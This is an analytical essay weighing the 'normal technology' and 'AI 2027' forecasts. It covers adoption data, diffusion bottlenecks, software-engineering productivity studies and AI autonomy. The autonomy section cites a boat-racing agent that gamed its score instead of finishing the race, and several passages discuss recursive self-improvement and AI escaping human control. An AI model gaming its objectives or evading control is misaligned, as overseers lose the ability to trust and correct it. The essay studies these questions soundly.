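# Normal technology or transformative AI: how two views score AI against past technologies

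## The two positions and what it means to score a technology

Researchers who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence disagree most about speed. Some expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people in control throughout. Others expect AI to match people at nearly all work within a few years, and then to change the world far faster than any earlier technology. Two texts published in April 2025 became the standard statements of these positions. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for slow change. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), presents the case for fast change as a scenario.

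Both sides compare AI with earlier technological change. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity in the second sentence of their essay. Kokotajlo and colleagues open by predicting that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Such a comparison is only as good as the similarity between the cases, so much of the argument is about which features AI shares with the earlier ones: how slowly people and organisations adopt it, whether it acts without direction, how many kinds of task it can do, and whether it can improve itself.

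### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean small. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. The two camps can therefore compare AI's importance to that of the same past technologies and still disagree about the pace of change and about who or what stays in charge.

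Narayanan and Kapoor describe today's AI as a tool. They predict that it will stay one for the foreseeable future, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades. They prescribe treating it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They present their prediction as a median outcome, without probabilities, and decline to guess what comes after the world they describe.

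The prediction also depends partly on whether people follow the prescription. When the AI 2027 team pressed them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) declined in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, saying that politics and institutions could still lead to radically different futures, including the one in AI 2027. That is candid, but it makes the view harder to test. If people lose control of AI, a critic can say that the prediction failed, and a defender can reply that nobody took the advice.

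The normal-technology view rests on a theory of how general-purpose technologies take effect. These are technologies with uses across most of the economy, such as electricity, the computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor adapt older work on how innovations spread and distinguish four stages. Invention is developing new methods, such as working out the principles of electromagnetism for electricity, or building large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for AI. Innovation is using those methods to make products and applications. Adoption is a person, team or firm deciding to use the technology. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it can require new habits, company structures and laws.

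Each stage needs its own evidence. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference pair methods with benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), products with uplift studies (trials of how much a product helps people do real work), early adoption with surveys, and the later adaptation of society with economic indicators. By this scheme, a record benchmark score is evidence about invention and little else. Narayanan and Kapoor accordingly say that people should not adopt their view because a new model disappoints, or abandon it because of a breakthrough. The logic is fair, but it means that only evidence from the later stages can count against their forecast, and that evidence arrives late.

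They also separate diffusion from deployment, which only makes a capability available to users. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but those people then need time to change how they work. Their core claim is that the slow steps come after invention and lie outside the AI system, in regulation, unwritten know-how and the routines of organisations. Such a step is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits the pace of the whole process however fast the other steps become. For example, a model that finds promising drugs in an afternoon does not by itself shorten the clinical trials.

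On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people can control AI through auditing, monitoring and limits on access without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values and expectations. They point out that a reader can accept their economics and reject their account of safety, or the reverse, because the two rest on largely different grounds.

### The transformative-AI views

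Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their forecast depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes an early version of the idea from the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee such an explosion. In the mathematics of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the outcome depends heavily on how long each cycle of improvement takes.

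The AI Futures Project set out its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to enter such a loop within two to ten years, and to come out of it capable enough that the usual arguments about what AI cannot do no longer matter. It predicts a continuous curve that becomes very steep rather than a sudden jump.

In their view, the curve leads to strong AGI (artificial general intelligence). *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which members of both camps wrote together, defines this as AI that can learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, operate autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do just as well but faster and more cheaply. The camps share this definition but disagree about how strong AGI would be developed.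 *AI 2027* expects it to follow from the automation of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they think no company could finish it in a laboratory. Developing it would take a feedback loop with the real world, which would be slow.

The AI 2027 forecasters have changed their dates much more than their mechanism. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and the median for both Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen was 2031. The year in the title was a plausible case, not anyone's central guess. By November 2025 the medians had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. A year later the group moved back toward earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial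 deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The milestones are not identical, so the dates do not compare exactly, but changes this large are a reason for caution about any single date. They also show that the mechanism and the dates are separate claims, since the arrival of strong AGI in 2035 would count against the latest forecast without refuting the mechanism.

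Others share the conclusion but not the dates or the route. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in the newsletter *Import AI 455* of a "reluctant" view that AI research is on its way to full automation. Clark does not expect this in 2026, but thinks a model could train its own successor within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept on a system that is not among the most advanced. Clark finds the future beyond that point nearly impossible to forecast, unlike people who write dated scenarios.

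In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the family of views more finely. He lists imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) and imminent transformation of society. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Williams leans towards doubting the speed and scale but thinks the direction is right, a position that doesn't fit a plain split between "fast" and "slow".

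### The order of the exchange

Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay followed two weeks later. The timing was a coincidence, since the essay's date depended on a Knight Institute symposium. The AI Futures Project replied that summer with objections to six of the essay's theses. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published their guide, in which they restated the thesis but declined to answer the reply point by point, because they thought it mostly failed to address their argument. The joint statement came in November 2025, after a workshop found no strong disagreements about the near term. Both camps published again on 10 November 2026. Lifland and colleagues released their shortened forecast, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. It restated the view that human and organisational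 change will set the pace, called AI a transformative general-purpose technology and announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

### Scoring a technology by its attributes

Attribute coding means scoring a technology on several stated features, so that one can compare it with other technologies feature by feature. For example, a scorer might rate electricity and the personal computer on the strength of the bottlenecks to diffusion and on generality, meaning the range of tasks a technology can take on without new development work for each. The table might look like this.

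| Technology | Diffusion bottlenecks | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | High: factory owners had to redesign their plants before the gains came | Low: a lamp, a motor and a heater each needed a design of their own |
| Personal computer | High: computers took decades to work their way through the economy | Medium: the same machine could do a new job, once somebody had written the program |

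The two technologies look alike on bottlenecks, so a forecaster who cares about the pace of uptake could use either as an analogue, a past case used as a guide to a new one. They differ on generality, but the score also depends on how the scorer defines that feature. Someone who took generality to mean breadth of final use would give electricity the top score, since people ended up putting it into almost everything.

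When we add AI as a third row, two people may disagree over its score. The same problem arises with the personal computer. About a fifth of US adults had adopted one within three years of the first mass-market release, but whether that is fast depends on whether we count users or hours of use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contains this objection to head counts of AI users. Disputes over scores are the easiest part of the argument to resolve, because better measurement can settle at least some of them.

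Two people may also agree on every score but disagree about an attribute's weight, meaning how far it should move the forecast. The AI Futures Project calls self-improvement the key point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are external, and that AI cannot remove them by improving its own technical design. Self-improvement is a crux for the AI Futures Project, meaning that a change of mind about it would change the project's forecast, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it is not a crux for them. They still give it some weight. In a footnote they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives, and Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" some such discontinuity occurs.

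The two sides may also disagree about which past cases belong in the table. The AI Futures Project compares a professional's use of a chatbot to a lawyer's consultation with a paralegal. If that comparison is right, AI is most like a new colleague, and the rows for electricity and the computer don't show what happens when an office gains a colleague. Narayanan prefers to compare AI to cranes and forklifts, which do the heavy lifting while an operator stays in control. Choosing between these comparisons requires evidence of how AI behaves at work and how much direction it needs, rather than more data on how quickly people bought personal computers.

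Neither camp uses a table like this one. The scoring frame is a reconstruction of their argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor have rejected something close to it. They deny that they sort technologies into "normal" and "abnormal" and then class AI as normal. They describe their thesis as a causal account of how AI affects society, from invention to diffusion. They also see each side's worldview as a tightly connected set of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, and they warn that mixing parts of the two may produce an inconsistent view. Scoring features one at a time makes this more likely.

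The reconstruction is still useful, because a causal account of electricity applies to AI only if AI shares the features that made those causes operate. If electricity's benefits came slowly because factory owners had to rebuild around it, the same lesson holds for AI to the extent that its users must rebuild too. Judging that extent means scoring AI, even if the judgement isn't called a score. The AI Futures Project openly argues from attributes. It calls AI abnormal because AI is so general, and in some ways so like a human, that people can fit it into their work with hardly any effort.

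Besides diffusion bottlenecks and generality, the dispute concerns self-improvement and autonomy, which is the extent to which a system pursues a goal over time without human direction or approval. Scores on several of these factors depend on the tasks a scorer has in mind. A verifiable task, such as writing a proof or a program with tests, has a result that one can check easily and clearly. An open-ended task, such as choosing a legal strategy, has no single correct result, and judging success takes skill or time. Kapoor and colleagues, in their restatement of November 2026, see a large and growing gap between AI's performance on the two kinds of task, so a scorer who looks at proofs will score the same system differently from one who looks at legal strategy.

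The attributes also affect one another, which a table doesn't show. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI companies with superintelligence could use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. If so, a high score on self-improvement would lower the score on bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect bottlenecks to affect self-improvement. A shortage of real-world data could hold it back, and AI can gather much of that data only as fast as people and organisations let it into their work.

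## Diffusion: how far people and organisations hold back the spread of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor think that limits slow every step between a new AI method and its effects on the economy. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay list these limits in order. Researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, which slows invention. Companies struggle to turn a capable model into a dependable product. Users need time to learn what the product is good for, and safety concerns keep them from using it where mistakes are dangerous. Finally, organisations, laws and norms have to change. The AI Futures Project disputes most of this list. Parts of the disagreement no longer depend on analogy with past technologies alone, because economists have surveyed AI use repeatedly since 2024 and software engineering now offers a fairly direct test.

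### The limits at each step

The main limit on turning a method into a product is the harm that errors can do. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. The developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which a better car could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which was then used to improve the car. This took them more than two decades because, for safety, each round could be only somewhat larger than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably the "capability-reliability gap". They expect it to slow even AI that books travel or answers customers, where a mistake is far less serious than a crash but still matters.

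The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that the two decades reflect how poorly current AI learns from limited data, and that AI can get better at this. This seems right about learning to drive but is less convincing about proving that a car is safe. A company has to show that its cars avoid rare accidents, which take many miles to observe however fast the cars learned.

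A separate obstacle is that much of an organisation's knowledge about its work exists only in people's heads, so AI companies can't train models on it in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI products will have to improve on the job, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Privacy rules and firms' reluctance to share sensitive data will often stop lessons learned in one firm from reaching others.

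For the safety limit, Narayanan and Kapoor relied at first on evidence from before chatbots. They had compiled a list of about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and make decisions about them on that basis. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that most of these applications still used decades-old statistical techniques, mainly simple regressions with a small set of hand-picked inputs. None used transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They gave safety as a major reason, since it is harder to foresee how more complex models will fail.

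Their best example was a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis.

Regulation also slows the spread of AI. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome some such limits, such as the curbs on automated trading that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices briefly collapsed. They regard others as failures. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising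 it.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that after finding a bottleneck, analysts should ask whether people can loosen it, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations. The score for diffusion could therefore change. If reformers succeed, the bottlenecks will weaken for reasons that have little to do with AI's capability, and the forecast of slow diffusion will prove partly wrong because people took the forecasters' advice.

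### Bold adopters and cautious ones

The AI Futures Project gives the bottlenecks a much lower score and considers the list of 50 applications outdated. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign an expensive contract, connect the tool to its computer systems and train its staff. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion now only has to open a browser. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also cites surveys in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year and 62% of programmers already used AI to help them code. Much of this use bypassed institutions, and some of it broke company policy.

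The project also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, but that the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. It gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" in the summer of 2025 after an untested update. The company briefly took it offline and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The project argues that a society that behaves like this will not wait decades for AI to become safe enough.

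The three groups that matter most in the project's scenario are AI companies, governments (especially politicians and their staff) and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use their own latest models immediately. For governments, the project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. For armed forces, it cites $800 million of contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. It concedes that AI is harder to introduce in factories, because they need robots and refitting, but expects AI to help with that too.

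This is also why the project gives little weight to how many hours people spend with AI. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon changed retail. In April 2025 journalists suggested that White House staff had used a chatbot to work out tariff rates, which would mean that one session was enough to affect world trade. The government denied it.

Bold adopters set the pace when they can take work or power from cautious ones. A law firm that drafts twice as fast may win its rivals' clients, so the rivals have to follow. But a bold hospital can't treat most of its neighbouring hospitals' patients, so those hospitals face less pressure to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor add that competition can waste the gains. They think that in legal services and scientific research, AI tends to escalate arms races whose benefits never reach society. In the AI 2027 scenario, only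 a handful of armies and AI companies have to move quickly, so the average adopter hardly matters and surveys of ordinary workers can't refute that part of the case.

In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who see rapid adoption are confusing deployment with diffusion. They say adoption should be judged by how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are keen users of AI themselves, called the number "frankly pretty depressing".

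They make the same complaint about the well-known chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months. Hardly anyone has time to change how they work in two months. The early users were curious people drawn by heavy publicity, and a year later the total had apparently grown only to 200 million.

Raw percentages do little to settle the argument over doctors' use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but that majority included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is far below the 76% in the other survey, probably because the two surveys asked different questions.

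The two sides nevertheless describe much the same behaviour. One member of the AI Futures Project is a doctor who often types a treatment plan into a model and asks it to check for red flags. Narayanan and Kapoor think asking for a second opinion is a sensible use, since even unreliable AI can catch errors. The project sees this as a deeper and more intimate use of AI than any sepsis score, while Narayanan and Kapoor see a doctor who still makes the decision, under malpractice law and a professional code. Neither side gives a figure for how often the model's answer changes the treatment, which one would need to choose between these readings.

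Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI feels faster than earlier technologies. They first attributed this feeling to bias, because the change people are living through seems larger than those they have already absorbed. They now think the feeling has a real cause. People who came to the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers to get cheaper and connections to get faster, and they learned gradually in the meantime. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that removing this delay has probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

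### Users, hours and firms in 2026

The main evidence on ordinary use in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came from an August 2024 survey. By then 40% of US adults had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). Most used it rarely, so it took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, which Narayanan and Kapoor converted into a labour productivity gain of 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists who ran the survey, found slightly more use by late 2024, when 23% of workers used it for their jobs in a given week, 9% used it every working day, and users reported savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours.

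In August 2026, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI and 40.5% of workers used it for work, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. It took up 5.3% of work hours and saved 2.1% of them. The share of workers using it and the share of hours spent on it had both fallen since May, when they were 45.2% and 6.3% in the same tracker (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*). Single quarters are noisy, though, and the longer trend is upward. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the share of hours saved rose from 1.6% in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later.

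Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of work hours saved by AI rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. It will reach 10% in about twenty years if it keeps rising by the same amount each year, or in about seven if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Two data points can't show whether growth is linear or exponential, and AI 2027 forecasts a steeper rise than either, so the averages don't yet rule out any of these forecasts. They do show that after three and a half years of chatbots, AI was saving the average American worker less than an hour a week.

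Counts of users support the critics more clearly. By the tracker's estimate, generative AI reached about 44% adoption at work in a third of the time that personal computers needed. The original study had found that it was spreading at work only as fast as the computer did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at almost 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The objection that head counts ignore hours of use still stands, and a chatbot costs much less than a computer did. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that diffusion is faster today than in the past, and by a simple count of users it now clearly is.

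Adoption is also "widespread but shallow", according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). A St. Louis Fed column of the same name (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40%. The drop is far steeper for individual tasks. At least a fifth of the people who do a task use AI for it in over 40% of tasks, but at least half do so in under 3%.

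Estimates of AI adoption in business vary with what surveys count. TechInformed summarises a Federal Reserve staff note that compares three surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI. A survey of workers found that about 41% used generative AI for work. The Atlanta Fed estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. This last figure is higher than the first partly because it counts workers rather than firms, which gives large companies more weight. The surveys also differ in wording, but the last two suggest that over a third of American workers are at a firm that has adopted AI and don't use generative AI for their own work. This gap illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion.

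Some groups also adopt AI much faster than the average. Among scientists in the same survey, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, AI assisted 3.2% of work hours in the third quarter of 2025 and 10.1% in the second quarter of 2026, after a peak of 12.7% in between. The figures are noisy because the group is small, but a tripling in nine months looks more like the critics' picture than the national average does. Bick and colleagues also found large differences between people who do very similar work, so the nature of the tasks can't be the only thing holding the slower users back, and some of them could presumably already use AI as much as their peers do.

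AI's effect seems even smaller outside work. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". Lambert accepts that AI is comparable in scale to the industrial revolution, but argues that most people have received no tangible new goods from AI and that society resists change more than it did in earlier eras.

### The bottleneck formula

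A short formula shows why the two sides can look at the same capable system and expect such different gains. Suppose that a job takes one unit of time and that AI speeds up a share p of it by a factor s. The rest of the job, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the part that AI speeds up now takes p/s. The whole job takes the sum of the two, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can run in parallel. If AI does half of a job ten times faster (p = 0.5, s = 10), the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so the whole job could be at most twice as fast.

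| Share of work AI speeds up (p) | Gain if AI is 10 times faster | Gain if AI is 100 times faster | Gain if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The first row roughly matches the United States in August 2026. Workers spent 5.3% of their hours with AI and reported that it saved them 2.1%. If all of the saving came during the hours they spent with AI, then every 5.3 hours of that work would have taken 7.4 without it. This gives a speed-up of about 1.4 on about 7% of all work. Even if AI did this 7% instantly, it would add only 8% to what the average worker gets done. Faster models therefore can't produce a large gain unless workers use AI for much more of their work.

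The other end of the table explains what the AI 2027 camp expects. When AI is 100 times faster, increasing its share of the work from 90% to 99% raises the gain from 9 to 50, and covering the last 1% would raise it to 100. So the argument depends on whether better AI can take over the last few per cent of a job and bring p to 1.

The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only dispute is whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything a human can. The blogger expects that it will, because a company can pay people to record themselves doing any task that AI can't yet do, then train the next model on the recordings.

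Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why p stays below 1 however good the models get. One is that human work changes. When a firm can delegate a decision to AI, so can its competitors, and the decision no longer gives the firm an advantage. People then turn to harder decisions, some of which don't exist yet. For this reason, Narayanan argued in the keynote to machine-learning researchers that no laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. Past automation has followed this pattern, but the argument assumes that people will always find some harder decision at which they are still better than the machine, and theahura denies that they will.

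Their other reason holds regardless of AI's capability. People can require, by law or professional norm, that a human answer for the result, which keeps some of the work human even if AI could do it better. theahura leaves this out of the argument. But people may comply with such a rule in form only. If a human must approve each decision but spends three seconds on it, the rule does little to slow the process.

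The formula also treats the unassisted part of the job as fixed, but it can grow or shrink, and software engineers have seen both happen. When AI produces more, people may have more to check, which makes the gain smaller than the formula predicts. An organisation can also make the gain larger by redesigning the process so that the slow step shrinks or disappears, much as factory owners eventually did with electric power.

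### Software as a test

Software is close to a best case for rapid diffusion. AI is better at coding than at almost any other professional work, programmers adopted it early, and few regulations restrict its use. If bottlenecks outside the AI system still limit the gains in software, they will probably limit them more in medicine or law.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide software engineering into a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write the code, then test it, integrate it and take responsibility for it. AI has shrunk the middle layer, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the outer two are hard to automate for reasons that better models won't remove. Deciding requires an understanding of users, markets and the firm's priorities. Delivering requires somebody who is accountable when the software fails.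 Both require people who understand the system deeply, and that understanding takes time to develop.

They point out that writing code was never most of the job. A 2019 review of earlier studies put it at 9% to 61% of developers' time. If AI sped up nothing else, then by the formula even instant coding would multiply output by between 1.1 and 2.6. That range is too wide to treat p as a known quantity.

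Fortune (2026) describes how Narayanan later drew the idea as two burgers. The one for traditional work has a thick patty, and the one for work with AI has a sliver of meat between swollen buns. When the patty shrinks, the buns become a larger share of the work even if they take no more hours than before. For engineers to stay employed, the hours spent on the bun layers have to grow too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this, since cheaper software has always led people to want much more of it.

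So far, their evidence on jobs fits the argument. When they examined the much-publicised AI layoffs at the software companies Block, Snap and Intuit, they found that the reasons were financial pressure, an activist investor and surplus management layers. New York State asks firms that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026 only one firm had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the announcements. Firms may under-report, and the authors say that layoffs are the wrong place to look for AI's effect on jobs, because AI reduces hiring before it causes dismissals. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that employment of US software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI.

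A better test measures output at several points along the chain. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared what the two produced afterwards. The changes in output below are for developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone on a task.

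| Stage | Output after adopting all the AI tools, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but the output of finished software rose by 30%. The researchers also studied four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new products has risen overall since mid-2025, though it changed little in one marketplace. Total use of new products in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra products may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

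Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, at 0.25. This is far below 1, so extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review and release it. In the standard form of such a model, output is (aX^r + (1 − a)H^r)^(1/r), where X is the code coming in, H is human effort and a is the weight on code. An elasticity of 0.25 gives r = −3, so as X grows without limit, its term goes to zero and output approaches a fixed multiple of H. With equal weights (a = 0.5) and human effort held constant, an infinite supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

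These results support Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite them, but also give their critics some evidence. Autocomplete on its own raised releases by about 10%, against 30% for the full set of tools, so each improvement in AI still led to more releases despite the human stages. Demirer and colleagues leave open how much further releases will rise, which they think depends on whether future tools write code that needs less review or take over the later stages themselves. Their data exclude internal company software, which can be useful without anyone having to find it in a crowded app store, and measure quality only indirectly.

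*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm that paid for AI coding tools without limits on use. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each one's output before and after they started using AI.

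The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Very little changed when the order came. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, kept climbing as they continued to use it, and doubled only after about nine months. The developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that the firm later reversed stayed flat, though that measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

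The researchers are more certain of the direction of the effect than of its size, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. In their main estimate, AI accounts for a gain of about 1.5 times, and company-wide changes account for the rest of the doubling. They regard even the 1.5-times gain as an upper bound for a typical firm.

The doubling is consistent with the 30% rise in releases because the two studies measure different stages of software development. Demirer et al. also found that pull requests more than doubled. He et al. didn't measure releases or whether customers benefited from the extra code, so the later stages may limit this firm as much as they limit others.

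A defender of the normal-technology view can point out that even a willing firm with unlimited tools needed ten months, and that the gain came from people slowly learning to work differently. Old systems also limited the gain. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones the increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. Most large organisations have a lot of old code. Someone who expects transformation can answer that ten months is far shorter than the decades electrification took, and that the firm doubled a core measure of output with tools that have since improved.

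The more important evidence comes from review, which is part of the "deliver" layer. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so the average reviewer's load doubled. This is the kind of human bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and the firm dealt with it largely by relying less on human review and more on AI review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes with a written review comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

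In the formula's terms, the firm raised p by handing part of the slow step to AI within months, without waiting for evidence that machine review was as good as human review. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the firm's engineers still answer for the product, and that review is only one part of delivering it. In their June essay they treated badly supervised AI as an exception that makes the news because it is rare, but they also called the lack of data on it one of the most critical gaps in the field. At this firm, by April 2026, almost a third of changes had no human reviewer. If other firms do the same and their software holds up, the accountability bottleneck is weaker than the normal-technology view requires. If code that no human reviewed starts to fail in ways that reversal rates didn't show, firms will have to bring the reviewers back and will lose much of the speed they gained.

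## Autonomy: whether AI is a tool or an agent

The software firm that He and colleagues studied gave AI more autonomy by letting more code through without a human reviewer. People at the firm made that choice, and they could have chosen either way regardless of how capable the model was. But "autonomy" can also mean what a system can do by itself, or the risk that it acts against its owner's wishes. It helps to score these three meanings separately, because a single score would mix them up.

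Unaided work means the length and difficulty of the tasks a system can finish without help. Authority is what people let a system do without approving each action, such as spending money or driving on public roads. Independent aims are goals a system pursues that nobody intended it to have. A system can have much of one and little of another, as these cases show.

| System | Unaided work | Authority | Independent aims |
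|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem | High: 11 days of work | Low: they wrote a proof for a program to check | Low: a person chose the goal |
| An automated share-trading program | Low: it repeats one narrow kind of decision | High: it buys and sells without asking | None: it follows its owner's rules |
| An agent trained to play a boat-racing game | Low: it plays one short game | None outside the game | Some: it circled for points and never finished the race |

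The case in the top row dates from September 2026, when Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which mathematicians had proved on paper in the 1990s. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents wrote the proof under one researcher. The boat in the bottom row is a mild case, because it pursued the score its designers had set. They had failed to notice that a high score did not require doing well in the race.

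### Power and intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI will remain a tool is mainly about authority. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they first claim that power matters more than intelligence, defining power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

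Narayanan and Kapoor split the usual fear about advanced AI into two steps. AI may gain more power as it becomes more capable, and AI with enough power may escape human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, so people have to intervene at one of the two steps. Those who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep very capable AI from gaining power, so they work on alignment, in the hope that a powerful system will act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from gaining that much power.

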